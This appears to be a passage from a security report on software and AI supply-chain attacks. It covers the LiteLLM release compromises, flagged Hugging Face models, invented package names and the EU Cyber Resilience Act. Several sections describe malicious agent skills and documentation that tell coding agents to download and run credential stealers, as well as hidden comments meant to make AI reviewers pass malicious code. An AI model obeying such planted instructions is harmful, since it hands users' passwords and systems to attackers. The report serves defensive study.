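The number of victims is much less certain, because automated systems inflate download counts. OECD's *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide* (2026), a machine-written summary in its AI incident database, puts the number of affected software pipelines at 434,000, more than three times the number of downloads. Copies on company servers could explain some of the difference, but the figure may also include pipelines that used LiteLLM without receiving a malicious version.

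### How one takeover leads to another

The LiteLLM compromise was one step in a longer campaign. Datadog Security Labs traces the campaign from Trivy through npm packages, Aqua Security's private GitHub repositories and the security company Checkmarx to PyPI. Three days after the LiteLLM compromise, the attackers published malicious versions of telnyx, a package for phone and messaging services.

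A takeover can keep spreading because some people who install a malicious package maintain other packages. Their machines hold publishing keys, and attackers can use each key to take over another package and reach its users.

Suppose one download in 40,000 gives the attackers control of another package as popular as LiteLLM. The 119,000 downloads would then lead to about three more takeovers, and those three would lead to about nine. At one in 200,000, each takeover would lead to only 0.6 others on average, and the campaign would die out. Nobody knows the real rate, and most packages have far fewer users than LiteLLM. But removing a malicious release quickly matters, because halving the time it is available roughly halves the number of takeovers that follow from it.

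### October: the key that nobody revoked

After March, LiteLLM's developers rebuilt their release process and brought in Google's Mandiant team and the security firm Veria Labs, but the new process still published malware on 21 October.

According to *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026), the trouble began on 27 May, when someone accidentally put a settings file with a master key in a public GitHub repository. LiteLLM had published an update on its "security hardening" the day before. The leaked key gave access to LiteLLM's Agent Platform, an experimental system in which AI agents write code and propose changes on GitHub.

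The team soon noticed and overwrote the file's history. This couldn't erase copies that other people had made, and GitHub can keep serving an overwritten version to anyone who has its address. The reliable remedy was to revoke the key, which would make any copies useless. The team listed the master key for revocation but never revoked it.

On 10 October, 136 days after the leak, an attacker used the key to enter the Agent Platform. The platform's agents needed a GitHub token to propose changes. A token for a limited account would have been enough, but the developers had provided one belonging to the owner of LiteLLM's whole GitHub organisation. The attacker copied it and could then do almost anything in any of the company's repositories. GitHub normally requires a second proof of identity before sensitive changes, but not when they are made with this type of token.

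That evening the attacker ran workflows in temporary branches of two repositories and stole two engineers' tokens. The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026) reports that the attacker deleted the records of these runs minutes later. The attacker also searched other internal systems, mainly for keys to paid AI models.

Eleven days passed before the release. The attacker first tried to change the release process through an ordinary proposal, which would have attracted less attention, but couldn't get the necessary approval. The attacker then used the owner's token to override the protection and changed the process to take LiteLLM's code from "Berri-AI/litellm" instead of the genuine "BerriAI/litellm", adding a hyphen that a reviewer could easily miss.

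Publishing normally required an engineer to start the release and a special account, tied to a device in LiteLLM's office, to approve it. The company had relaxed this rule the same week to release fixes more often, letting any second engineer give the approval. The attacker had two engineers' tokens and used one to start the release and the other to approve it.

Version 1.107.0 reached PyPI at 11:39 UTC (4:39 a.m. in California). Seven minutes later, the process also published Docker images. Several general labels, including "latest" and "main-stable", pointed to the malicious images, so users who were unaffected in March because they ran the official image could now be affected.

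Like 1.82.8, the October version ran its malware every time Python started, as Singh (2026) found in *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor*. It stole similar credentials, along with passwords saved in browsers and the keys for model providers stored in the gateway's database. It also gave the attackers continuing access to the machine.

Lidor Machluf, a researcher at the security company Upwind, reported the attack at 12:06, and LiteLLM's staff learned of it almost an hour later. The table compares this response with those in March.

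| Release | Upload to first report | First report to quarantine | Total time on PyPI |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM 1.82.7, 24 March | 1 h 19 min | 1 h 12 min | 2 h 32 min |
| telnyx, 27 March | 1 h 45 min | 1 h 57 min | 3 h 42 min |
| LiteLLM 1.107.0, 21 October | 27 min | 1 h 17 min | 1 h 44 min |

Discovery came much sooner in October, but the quarantine took about as long after the first report as it had for LiteLLM in March. The Docker images stayed up for another 57 minutes while the team woke the people who had access to them. At March's download rate, 104 minutes on PyPI would have resulted in about 80,000 downloads. The true number may be quite different, since some users probably became more careful after March.

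### Why the repairs after March did not help

Before the October attack, LiteLLM's developers had made most of the fixes they promised in March. These were good responses to what had happened in March, but the October attacker got in a different way.

| Repair after March | What it guards against | What happened in October |
|---|---|---|
| Separate environments for tests, security scans and publishing | A malicious tool that reads publishing passwords | The attacker had an owner's token and needed no such tool |
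| Fixed versions of the tools in the release process | A malicious update to one of those tools | The attacker changed where the process got LiteLLM's code |
| Short-lived credentials for publishing on PyPI | A thief who uploads files with a stolen PyPI token | The attacker made LiteLLM's own process upload the files |
| Signed Docker images | Images that somebody else made or altered | LiteLLM's own process signed the malicious images |
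| New passwords and keys for everything the March attack might have exposed | Later use of what the March attackers stole | The attacker used a key that leaked in May |

The approval rule on the release settings did stop the attacker's first attempt, and overriding it left traces in the logs. But someone with the owner's powers could eventually get around any rule in the repositories. The company had already relaxed the rule on approving releases, and Wang acknowledges that the attacker could have done so otherwise.

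Revoking the master key in May would probably have stopped this attack, and giving the Agent Platform a limited token would have made it much harder. Both precautions are well established and take little effort. LiteLLM's developers made serious mistakes, but they may not have been unusually careless, since they found the leaked key quickly and knew that they had to revoke it. A company with a good procedure can still fail because one step is never done, and users can't see this from outside.

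A developer who read about the repairs in April had sensible reasons to trust LiteLLM more than before, because the new release process was better and LiteLLM had published a detailed account of its failures. But those reasons applied only to the process as it stood in April. They didn't cover an experimental platform with an owner's token, or a rule that the company would relax in October.

### Older cases

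Two earlier attacks used some of the same weaknesses. In December 2022, PyTorch's nightly versions, which it publishes daily for people who want the newest features, needed a package called torchtriton. PyTorch distributed the genuine package from its own site. Without breaking into PyTorch's accounts or systems, an attacker registered the same name on PyPI, and pip preferred PyPI's version. For about five days, people who installed a nightly version on Linux could get a package that copied SSH keys and other files.

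The Ultralytics attack of December 2024 resembles both LiteLLM cases. Users noticed a hidden cryptocurrency miner in the package. The attacker had opened a pull request on GitHub from a branch whose name contained commands, and an automated workflow ran them. This let the attacker insert the miner during the project's own release build, so the public source code looked clean, as it did with LiteLLM in March. The maintainers removed the malicious versions, but days later the attacker published two more using an old PyPI token that nobody had revoked.

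In May 2026, according to LiteLLM, attackers published malicious versions of more than 170 npm packages and two PyPI packages, including the official package for using Mistral's models. LiteLLM wasn't affected that time, because it contacts Mistral's service directly instead of using the package.

### When attackers enter the hub

Attackers can also target the site that serves the components. In July 2026, an AI agent system used a malicious dataset to enter the production systems that run Hugging Face's live site. Hugging Face found no tampering with public models or packages.

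A break-in at a dominant hub could still put far more users at risk than a stolen LiteLLM token. For many models, Hugging Face holds the files, the change history and the scan results, so an intruder with enough access could alter both a model and the records used to check it.

Users and their programs downloaded the search tool's embedding model 1.55 billion times in seven months, or about 5,000 times a minute. At that rate, they would download an altered copy roughly 770,000 times if it stayed up for as long as LiteLLM's March releases did. Most projects would accept it automatically because they are set to fetch the current version.

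## Why do components known to be unsafe stay in use?

PyPI blocked LiteLLM's malicious releases within hours, but thousands of models on Hugging Face stay available with a public security warning, and developers keep using them. Many of the warnings are probably wrong. Even a correct warning often doesn't reach the people who use the model, and it is unclear who should pass it on.

### Where flagged models end up

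Protect AI, one of the companies that scan models for Hugging Face, publishes its results in a database. In January 2026 the database listed 16,977 flagged models, each with at least one warning. In *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) traced where people use these models. They searched GitHub for each model's exact name, then used Hugging Face's records to find models fine-tuned from the flagged ones and applications on the site that mention them.

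| Where the researchers looked | Flagged models found there | Extent of use |
|---|---|---|
| Code on GitHub | 3,757 (22.1%) | 21,313 references in 5,040 repositories |
| Packages published from GitHub repositories | 68 (0.4%) | 185 packages, mostly ready-made images for running a program |
| Fine-tuned descendants | 136 (0.8%) | 419 models with 22,963 downloads |
| Applications hosted on Hugging Face | 657 (3.9%) | 1,239 applications |

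The search missed private code and programs that build the model's name while running, so the true numbers may be higher. But a file can contain the name without any program loading the model.

### How the code loads them

To see what developers do with flagged models, Nguyen and colleagues analyzed 1,156 non-test Python files that mention one, drawn from 817 repositories. They replaced every flagged model's name with the same placeholder and converted each file into a graph of the code's parts and the links between them. A link can show, for example, that a value passes into a function or that a condition decides whether a line runs. They kept only the parts connected to the model's name. They replaced specific function names with general labels so that the same structure would look the same in different projects.

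An algorithm then looked for the structures that recurred most often, up to 50 for each framework. The researchers dropped patterns that were only parts of larger ones, which left 195 in four groups. In the simplest group, the code passes the model's name directly to a function that downloads or loads the model. In the second, it stores the name in a variable first, and in the third, it goes through a function that the developer wrote. In the fourth, it uses the model only if a condition is met.

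None of the patterns included a provenance check, such as comparing the file's hash with the publisher's. Even the conditions in the fourth group only determined practical matters, such as which model to load or whether the machine already had a copy.

This method finds common habits, so it would miss a check that only a few careful projects make. It would also tend to miss version pinning, because developers usually pin a model by writing its version as text in the line that loads it, and the researchers deleted nearly all text values from the graphs except the models' names. The result is good evidence that developers rarely write their own checks, but weak evidence about how many pin the version they use.

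Nguyen and colleagues also judged that 553 of the 554 code paths that load flagged models could trigger the reported problem. Of these, 272 used functions they classed as having no safeguard, 261 omitted or turned off an available safeguard, and 20 involved Keras or TensorFlow models with risky operations.

The figure of 553 is probably too high because it treats settings that developers left out as if they had turned them off. PyTorch now restricts pickle files by default, and recent versions of Transformers choose a model's safetensors file if there is one, so many of these paths may be safe on an up-to-date machine. The risk is clearest in 48 paths where the developer had turned on the remote-code flag.

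### One model in 449 repositories

The researchers' main example is lxyuan/distilbert-student, their short name for a model that classifies text in several languages as positive, neutral or negative. Protect AI's scanner reported that the model's pickle file could run code when loaded. The model's name appears in 449 GitHub repositories and 82 Hugging Face applications. Five of the repositories publish images that contain the model. People who use the Hugging Face applications may never learn which model they are relying on.

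Other developers have fine-tuned one model into 24 new models, which together account for 11,925 downloads, more than half the total for the 419 descendants in the study. Only four of the 24 have moved to safetensors. Most of the others had no scan results, though several triggered warnings about the functions their pickle files import.

A descendant of an unsafe model, such as a fine-tuned version, can inherit a backdoor or an altered tokenizer, but it normally does not inherit a malicious instruction in a pickle file. That instruction runs when the developer loads the original model, and it may infect the developer's machine. When the developer saves the fine-tuned model, however, Python writes a new file with new instructions, so the new model can still be clean. A descendant in pickle format therefore inherits a risky format but not necessarily dangerous code.

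### How many of the warnings are right?

A flagged model is not necessarily malicious. Protect AI's *PAIT-PKL-101* describes one category of flag, for pickle files with a suspicious instruction that the company has not conclusively found to be malicious. Other flagged models may be researchers' tests, such as one that *Some Models Pose Security Risk* links to a South Korean research network.

The word "vulnerable" can also be misleading when applied to pickle files. A pickle file is dangerous only if somebody has put harmful instructions in it, whereas an outsider can exploit a known vulnerability in a package even if the package's author is honest.

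There is no public evidence that *distilbert-base-multilingual-cased-sentiments-student* contains malicious code. Its Hugging Face page describes an ordinary training run from May 2023 and has shown almost 1.9 million downloads in a single month. An attack on that many machines would probably have come to light. The page also lists a safetensors version, which many users will have loaded instead of the pickle file.

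The flagged model with the most references, 976 in 350 repositories, is a tiny one that Hugging Face made for automated tests of its own software. YOLO11, from the company Ultralytics, has the most descendants, 100 of the 419. Scanners often raise false alarms about YOLO models.

A rough calculation suggests that at most about one in 16 of Protect AI's flags is correct. Ali and Case's two counts together come to about one malicious model in 2,250 recent uploads. At that rate, the 2.43 million models on the hub in January 2026 would include about 1,080 malicious ones, and the calculation assumes Protect AI flagged them all. The real share could be quite different, because older uploads may be more or less risky than recent ones.

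The number of projects at risk is also smaller than it first appears. Only 817 of the 5,040 repositories mention a flagged model in Python code outside tests, and they mention only 289 flagged models there, 1.7% of the total. These counts miss some real uses. For example, the automation tool activepieces uses distilbert-student in code written in another language.

Hundreds of projects still appear to load models that carry a warning, with no sign in the code that anyone considered it. Developers may have looked into some of the warnings and rightly dismissed them. But if a warning is correct, little in these programs would stop an attack. Nguyen and colleagues did not compare these models with similar ones that carry no warning, so we can't tell from their figures whether the warnings deter any developers.

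### Why warnings do not reach users

Many developers adopted these models before any warning appeared. Protect AI began scanning the hub in late 2024, more than a year after distilbert-student came out. Someone who chose the model in 2023 has little reason to visit its page again, because their program downloads it by name.

Developers get better warnings about unsafe packages than about unsafe models. Tools such as npm audit, pip-audit and GitHub's Dependabot check a project's packages against public lists of known vulnerabilities and alert the developer to matches. Nguyen and colleagues found no mature equivalent for models. A project's list of packages seldom includes its models, and warnings about models have no standard format that programs can read.

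Developers who do see a warning may not learn much from it. Palo Alto Networks' *jameslahm / yoloe*, an entry for an image model on the current site of Protect AI's database, gives a threat code, a one-line description and the verdict "Unsafe", but doesn't explain what the suspicious code does. For the most serious pickle warnings, Protect AI's *PAIT-PKL-100* recommends switching to a format such as safetensors. If that is impossible, it recommends that the user report the failed scan to the model's creator.

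Poor lineage records make it hard to warn people who use models derived from an unsafe one. For example, Hugging Face's model card *distilbert-new2* describes a model fine-tuned from distilbert-student. It names the parent but describes the training data as "an unknown dataset", and most of its other sections contain only "More information needed". A tool could at least use the parent's name to trace the connection. Many publishers leave that name out, which leaves no way to pass a warning about the parent on to the descendant's users.

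### Removal without a recall

When Hugging Face removes a malicious model, people who have already downloaded it usually have to find out for themselves, unlike car owners, who get a letter from the manufacturer about a recall. In the case of the fake OpenAI model, HiddenLayer published the advice for victims. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* is an advisory from the discoverers of another fake model, written for people who downloaded it before Hugging Face took it down. It recommends treating any computer that loaded the model as compromised and replacing its passwords and keys. There is no public sign that Hugging Face contacted the downloaders in either case.

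The hosting platform could not have reached everyone who had downloaded the removed model, because anyone can download a public model without an account. A program that requests a removed model will get an error, which prevents new infections, but a program with its own copy may keep using it.

Hugging Face also can't control copies on other sites. The AI company Clarifai, for example, offers distilbert-student on its own platform (Clarifai, *distilbert-base-multilingual-cased-sentiments*). If Hugging Face removed the original, Clarifai would have to notice and decide for itself what to do with its copy.

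Deleting an account can even create a new danger. SC Media's *Hugging Face model namespace reuse poses AI supply chain risk* reports that a stranger could register a deleted account's name and upload a malicious model under the old model's name. Programs that still used that name would then download the malicious model. Unit 42, the Palo Alto Networks research team that discovered the problem, found a similar risk when a model moves to a new owner. Hugging Face redirects requests from the old name so that existing programs keep working, but if the original owner deletes their account, someone else could register its name and take over those requests.

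### Who should have to act?

Users have the most direct interest in acting, and only they know where a model runs and what it could access there. After an infection, only they can replace their passwords. But warnings may never reach them, and investigating one can take more effort than it is worth to a single user. Most would also struggle to tell whether a flag on a pickle file is a false alarm.

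A model's owner can often solve the problem for everyone at once. If each of the 449 projects that mention distilbert-student spent an hour on the warning, the total would be more than eleven working weeks. The owner could probably delete the pickle file in a few minutes, although this might break older programs that need it. But people who share a model for free have promised its users nothing, and many have moved on. A legal duty to respond could lead some to stop publishing, and it would have no effect on owners who are the attackers.

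Hubs can reach far more users than any single owner can. Nguyen and colleagues found that projects built on many frameworks rely on the same few Hugging Face functions to download models. They suggest that these functions should warn developers or ask for approval before fetching a flagged model. Hugging Face could handle recalls similarly by publishing the hashes of malicious files it has removed and having its software check for them on users' machines, so it would not need to know who had downloaded what.

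The main objection to warning about flagged models or blocking them is that false alarms would spread as widely as correct ones. If only one flag in 16 is right, developers who saw a warning at every download would learn to click past it, and blocking every flagged model would break much working software. Hugging Face could avoid most of this by interrupting downloads only when a person has confirmed the attack. That would take staff, but far less work than having thousands of users investigate separately.

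Companies that sell products know their customers and earn money from the components they use. They can include the cost of checking those components in their prices, and a court or regulator can find them if they don't check. But a small company may know no more about a model than any other user.

Hubs and sellers should probably carry most of the responsibility. A hub can tell everyone about a confirmed attack with little effort per user, while a seller can check what its own product does with a component and contact the people affected. Unpaid maintainers can help a lot by responding, but a system that depends on them will fail whenever they are busy or have lost interest.

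### What the EU Cyber Resilience Act requires

The European Union has put most of the legal duty on sellers. Its Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, covers hardware and software products on the EU market and calls the companies responsible for them manufacturers, even if they make only software. The law also creates a category of open-source software stewards. Fermigier (2026), in *Cyber Resilience Act*, a French review of the law's effects on free software, describes stewards as organizations, such as foundations, that give lasting support to open-source projects intended for commercial use.

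| | Since 11 September 2026 | From 11 December 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers | Report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents | Also check third-party components, and correct or withdraw products that break the rules |
| Open-source stewards | No new duties | Keep a documented cybersecurity policy and encourage developers to handle vulnerabilities well |

Stewards' duties start in December 2027, as stated in the *Guide to the EU CRA Sept 11 Deadline for Manufacturers* (2026) from OpenSSF, a foundation that works on open-source security. Some accounts give an earlier date, including TechTarget's, which lists stewards among those who have had to report since September. Only the article on manufacturers' reporting took effect then.

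According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page, a manufacturer that learns of an exploited vulnerability or a severe incident must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. It must send a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available for a vulnerability, or within a month for an incident. It must also inform affected users, which hubs don't do when they remove a model.

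Suppose a company sold a program that included LiteLLM 1.107.0, the malicious October release, and discovered this at noon on 21 October. Fermigier gives malicious code running in a product as an example of a severe incident, so the first warning would have been due by noon the next day. The reporting duties also cover products sold before September and those the manufacturer no longer supports. But manufacturers don't have to search their old products for problems, according to *CRA reporting obligations*, a guide by the law firm Addleshaw Goddard.

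A company whose product contains distilbert-student does not have to file a report just because a scanner flagged the model. The reporting rules apply only once someone exploits a vulnerability or a severe incident occurs. Even then, Fermigier notes, the rules cover a flaw in a component only if the product contains the faulty code and can run it.

From December 2027, the Cyber Resilience Act will require manufacturers to take reasonable care that third-party components do not make their products insecure. Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *The Cyber Resilience Act's obligations for open source software* points out that this includes components from non-commercial projects. A company that ignored a public warning about a model would then find it harder to argue that it had taken reasonable care.

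The Act leaves out many AI systems. The engineering firm that built the search tool uses it only internally, so the firm is not selling a product. Web services are also outside the Act unless they form part of a product. Under non-binding guidance that the Commission published in July 2026, individual contributors and projects that make no money are largely exempt. Stewards can't be fined at all, and small companies can't be fined for missing the 24-hour deadline.

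The Act may still affect volunteers. OpenSSF expects manufacturers to contact maintainers for help when they trace a vulnerability to an open-source component. A company with 24 hours to report may need a quick reply, though the maintainers don't have to give one. The Act allows for voluntary security certificates that would spare each manufacturer from checking the same open-source project, but Fermigier reports that no such scheme exists yet and that it is still unclear who will pay the maintainers.

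Lack of awareness is another problem. Greenbone's *The September 2026 CRA Deadline* (2026) cites a survey by OpenSSF and Linux Foundation Research in which 66% of software producers were unfamiliar with the Cyber Resilience Act (CRA).

Hubs have the fewest obligations under the new rules. Hosting other people's open-source files does not by itself count as putting a product on the market, so the Act probably doesn't require Hugging Face to tell users that a model they downloaded is malicious.

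## What changes when AI agents choose the components?

When a coding agent picks a package, it may install and run it before the developer has seen its name. The developer then has no chance to look for warnings first, as they could if they had picked the package themselves.

### From a request to running code

Suppose the developer of the search tool asks an agent to extract the tables from the firm's PDF manuals. The agent either uses a package name it learned in training or looks one up. It installs the package, which may run a script during installation, then writes and tests code that uses it. By the time the developer reads the result, the package's code has already run with the agent's permissions, which are often the developer's own.

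Many agents ask before they install anything, but the developer may see only a short command. Aikido, a security company, gives the example of an agent that offers to install unused-imports, a malware package with a plausible name for a tool that tidies JavaScript code. The genuine package is eslint-plugin-unused-imports.

Agents rarely add new packages. In *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, Twist and Zhang (2025) examined 26,760 changes that agents had proposed to projects on GitHub. They found that 1.3% added a new dependency, and the agent specified a version in 75% of those cases.

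The agents did not always choose a safe version, though. *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* (2026) examined dependencies that agents and people added or updated, and found that 2.5% of the agents' 37,574 choices had a known vulnerability at the time, compared with 1.6% of the 40,110 that people made. The agents' mistakes were also harder to fix. The nearest safe release was a new major version, which can break existing code, for 36.8% of the agents' vulnerable choices and 12.9% of people's. One possible reason is that models reproduce old version numbers from their training data. The packages were flawed rather than malicious, and newer agents may do better.

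### Names that models make up

An agent that relies on memory may also name a package that doesn't exist. If an attacker has already registered that name, the agent installs the attacker's code. Bar Lanyado of Lasso Security described such attacks in 2023, and Seth Larson suggested the word "slopsquatting" for them in April 2025, according to Nesbitt (2025).

*We Have a Package for You!* (June 2024) is the best-known measurement of how often AI models recommend packages that do not exist. Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues gave programming questions to 16 models and collected 576,000 code samples in Python and JavaScript. They recorded every package the models told users to install, and also asked the models which packages the code needed. Nearly a fifth of the recommended packages did not exist. The average rate was 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones, and the nonexistent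 packages had 205,474 different names.

A made-up name is useful to an attacker only if models repeat it. The researchers reran 500 prompts that had produced such names, ten times each. Socket, another security company, reports that 43% of the names reappeared every time. *Package Hallucinations* (2025), the researchers' own summary, reports that about 60% reappeared at least once. An attacker can therefore predict many of the names that other people's models will suggest.

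Lanyado had already shown that people would install such a package. Models often recommended a nonexistent package called "huggingface-cli", so Lanyado published a harmless one under that name. Willison reports in *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations* that it had 30,000 downloads in three months. Automated systems probably made some of those downloads.

### Do newer models still do this?

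*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) put the same questions to five newer models in April 2026. In November, Churilov checked the suggested package names against the live registries, counting a name as invented only if no such package existed when the model suggested it.

| Model | Invented share of all package references | Python only | JavaScript only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 4.38% | 2.04% |
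| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 5.13% | 1.67% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 5.64% | 2.74% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 5.51% | 2.93% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 5.95% | 2.67% |

These rates are close to those of the commercial models of 2024, the best of which had a rate of 3.59%. The clearest improvement is that DeepSeek's open model now does about as well as the closed ones. The comparison between the years is rough because the 2024 figures did not go through the same corrections as Churilov's. Before those corrections, Churilov's rates were about a quarter higher, partly because correct code was counted as wrong when a package and its module had different names.

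The study also tested models that answered from memory, but many agents can search the web or a registry. Companies have released stronger models since April, which may invent fewer names.

All five models invented the same 104 names, so an attacker who registered one of them could reach users of several companies' models. These names made up less than 5% of the 2,282 different invented names but 42% of the invented references. But a registry can easily block a hundred names. PyPI's security team told Churilov that its rules left only 41 of the Python names on an earlier, longer list open to registration.

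### Have attackers used invented names?

Within about six months, somebody had registered 25 of Churilov's 2,282 names. One npm package contained malware, and the registry removed it. Two others were empty. Churilov did not inspect the remaining 22, and some may belong to researchers or people who liked the name. The models also suggested the names of at least 23 packages that the registries had already removed as malware.

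The list of shared names was public by accident for most of that time, but people registered the names on it no more often than the others. The groups were too small to rule out a modest effect.

These figures allow a rough estimate of the risk. If models invent 4.5% of the packages they mention, and somebody has registered 1.1% of the invented names, then about one mention in 2,000 leads to a newly registered package. If only the one known case was malicious, about one mention in 50,000 leads to malware. The true figure probably lies between the two, though attackers may raise it by registering the names that models suggest most often. Most developers would never come across such a package, but a large company whose agents install packages all day might.

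There is little evidence so far that criminals have chosen package names because models invent them. Aikido says only that unused-imports was "potentially" such an attack.

### Why it isn't enough to check that a package exists

If nobody has registered an invented package name, the installation fails and the agent can look for the right package. The attack works only after an attacker has registered the name, so checking that the package exists won't catch it. Spracklen and colleagues point out that the attacker can also write convincing documentation and set up a matching GitHub project.

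A real package can also be the wrong one. In *Slopsquatting*, Schipper (2026) looked up four Python packages that a recent paper had listed as invented and found that all four existed. One was tabula, which a model may suggest to a developer who wants to extract tables from PDF files. That developer would need tabula-py. The tabula package formats text tables, and its author last updated it in 2012.

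Giving a model relevant information from a package registry before it answers reduces how often it invents packages, but doesn't stop it entirely. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), this lowered the share of invented Python packages from 24.7% to 11.5%, averaged over eight models. Some of the models were very small, so leading models would probably have lower rates both with and without the information.

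An agent that searches the web can still be misled if the page it finds is wrong. Many companies now publish a file called llms.txt, which explains their products to AI agents. TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* reports that in August 2026, researchers found that such files on 120 domains referred to names nobody had claimed. The researchers registered one of the package names, and in less than an hour a Fortune 500 company's coding agent had contacted their server (The News International's *AI coding agents can be tricked in under an hour, researchers find*), having followed the documentation correctly.

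AI agents make up the names of code repositories and skills as well as packages. In *Beware of Agentic Botnets*, Spira, Cohen and colleagues (2026) found made-up repository names in up to 85% of requests and made-up skill names in up to 100%.

### How a skill spreads a mistake

A skill can spread one model's mistake to many agents. In *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, Eriksen traced an invented package, react-codeshift, to 47 skills written by a language model and added to a GitHub repository in October 2025. The package's name combines the names of two real tools, jscodeshift and react-codemod. Other people copied the skills, putting one in more than 30 repositories and translating another into Japanese. By January 2026, the invented name appeared in 237 repositories.

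Eriksen then registered the name with an empty package, so no attack followed. New packages that nobody uses typically get 60 to 100 downloads from automated systems on the first day and none afterwards. This one kept getting one to four a day, which Eriksen attributes to agents following the skills. The numbers are too small to confirm this, but an attack could succeed if just one agent installed a malicious package on a machine with valuable passwords.

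Skills can also be malicious from the start. Unit 42 explains that agents follow a skill's instructions using their own permissions, so a malicious skill can use any file, command or logged-in account that the agent can. The skill does not need to contain any code, because it can tell the agent to download and run a program, as the chat templates that targeted coding agents in November did.

### The ClawHub attacks

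OpenClaw is an AI assistant that can carry out tasks on its user's computer, and ClawHub is the marketplace for its skills. Early in 2026, Koi Security examined 2,857 skills on ClawHub and found that 341 (12%) were malicious, according to Intelligibberish's *341 Malicious Skills Found on ClawHub* (2026). OpenSourceMalware counted 386 malicious skills published between 31 January and 2 February, which posed as cryptocurrency trading tools and stole information from Macs and Windows computers. Bitdefender found that about 17% of the OpenClaw skills it analyzed were malicious, according to Unit 42.

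These counts probably overlap, and they describe a marketplace under attack. A single campaign accounted for 335 of the 341 malicious skills Koi found. Six of the other 2,522 skills were malicious, or about one in 420. That is still several times the rate Ali and Case found among new models on Hugging Face over the summer.

An audit by the security company Snyk (2026) reported critical security flaws in 13% of skills. Some of these flaws may be mistakes rather than attacks, because an honest author can write a skill that handles passwords carelessly.

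### A clean skill that turned malicious

The ClawHub skills were malicious when they appeared, so a careful review could have caught them. In July 2026, an attacker got around this kind of review by publishing harmless skills first. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* describes how the attacker copied the whole repository of Paperclip, a popular AI tool, and published it under a similar name. On 5 July, the copied skills appeared on skills.sh, a directory run by the cloud company Vercel. They were identical to the originals that day.

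On 11 July the attacker added a setup guide with instructions for agents to download and run a program that searched more than 100 places for passwords and access keys. The skills kept the same listings and the popularity they had built up. That day the leading skill ranked eighth on the site's trending list.

The main file of each skill still described only ordinary tasks. The malicious instruction was in the setup guide, which an agent would open only if it needed to install or start Paperclip. Splitting a skill into several files is normal, so that the agent doesn't have to read everything at once, but here anyone who read only the main file would miss the attack. The guide also described the attacker's copy as the only supported version and warned agents against the genuine package.

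The same attacker put two malicious packages on PyPI in July. Security researchers found the first in under two hours and the second within an hour. But the malicious skills stayed up for three weeks, until Zenity noticed them on 1 August. Vercel and Microsoft, which owns GitHub, removed them within 12 hours of Zenity's report, but copies may remain on users' machines.

By then skills.sh showed more than 1.7 million installs for the family. The number of victims is unknown and could be far smaller. The total counts installs rather than users across several skills that refer to each other, and some users probably installed them all. Individual skills showed almost 300,000 installs each, so if every user had installed all of them, there would be at most about 300,000 users. Some installs predate 11 July, and many agents would never have opened the setup guide.

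Zenity also found dozens of other dangerous skills and hundreds of reserved but empty names, according to TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever*.

A skill that refers to online content can become dangerous even if its own files never change. An audit on skills.sh's *react-modernization* page (2026) rated that skill a medium risk because its instructions include running scripts from GitHub. Whoever controls those scripts can change them after the audit.

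### Malware that looks well made

AI also helps attackers write the components. In *Amazon identifies North Korean hacker group behind open-source supply chain attacks* (AWS, published 29 July 2026 according to MeriTalk, updated in August), Amazon's security staff explain that broken English, thin documentation or copied code used to reveal malicious packages. Attackers can now use generative AI to produce thousands of lines of tidy, well-commented code around a backdoor, along with a believable project history and invented maintainers. They can also make every copy different, so scanners have no fixed pattern to search for.

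Amazon says that attackers are beginning to probe AI systems that review code. It expects them to hide instructions to the reviewer in comments or documentation, for example to skip a file or call it safe, but it gives no example of such an attack. The rest of Amazon's account is easier to believe, since an AI agent produced the fake Llama model of November.

### Can AI reviewers catch what people miss?

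Agents can check dependencies far more thoroughly than people do. Hardly any developer reads the code of eighty packages, let alone of every update, but an agent could do so in the time it takes to install them. It could also compare each package with its public source code, which would have exposed the March malware in LiteLLM.

AI has already helped in real investigations. Claude helped find that malware, but only after a frozen computer had raised suspicion. A separate AWS post describes how Amazon's researchers combined fixed rules with AI techniques to uncover a campaign of packages with little or no original code.

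Cheap reviews would also change the earlier calculation, in which a $400 review of a single component saved a firm only $75 on average. If an agent could do the same review for $5, with the same 30% chance of finding malware, reviewing all eighty packages would cost $400 and save about $6,000 in expected losses.

False alarms would reduce this benefit. If the agent wrongly flagged 5% of harmless packages, the firm would get about four false alarms per installation. An engineer might spend an hour on each, adding $400 to the cost. The review would still be worthwhile by this calculation. But at the assumed risk of one in 2,000 per package, about 24 installations in 25 would contain no malware, and an engineer who had seen only false alarms might stop investigating alarms.

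Results from DITTO, the scanner that uses a language model to judge pickle files, suggest that lower false-alarm rates are possible. Its rate of 0.7% would mean about one false alarm for every two installations of eighty packages. However, it missed many more malicious files when it used a weaker language model. Packages may also be harder to judge than pickle files, because many harmless packages contact servers or run commands. Models can also misjudge their own suggestions. In Spracklen and colleagues' experiment, the better models recognized the package names they had invented with about 80% accuracy, which would let about one in five through.

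Reading every line of a package also fails if the harmful code is missing or unreadable. Amazon describes packages that download their malicious code later, or that contain it in encrypted form and fetch the key only when they run. Some attackers divide the code among several packages that each look harmless. Few people would have the patience to read all of a project's packages together, but an agent that did might notice the connection. An unexplained block of encrypted data is also suspicious in itself.

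A firm can limit the damage from hidden instructions by using one agent to review packages and another to install them. If the reviewing agent has no passwords and cannot run commands, an attacker who deceives it can make it give a wrong verdict but cannot use it to steal anything.

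## How much do vetting and pinning reduce the risk?

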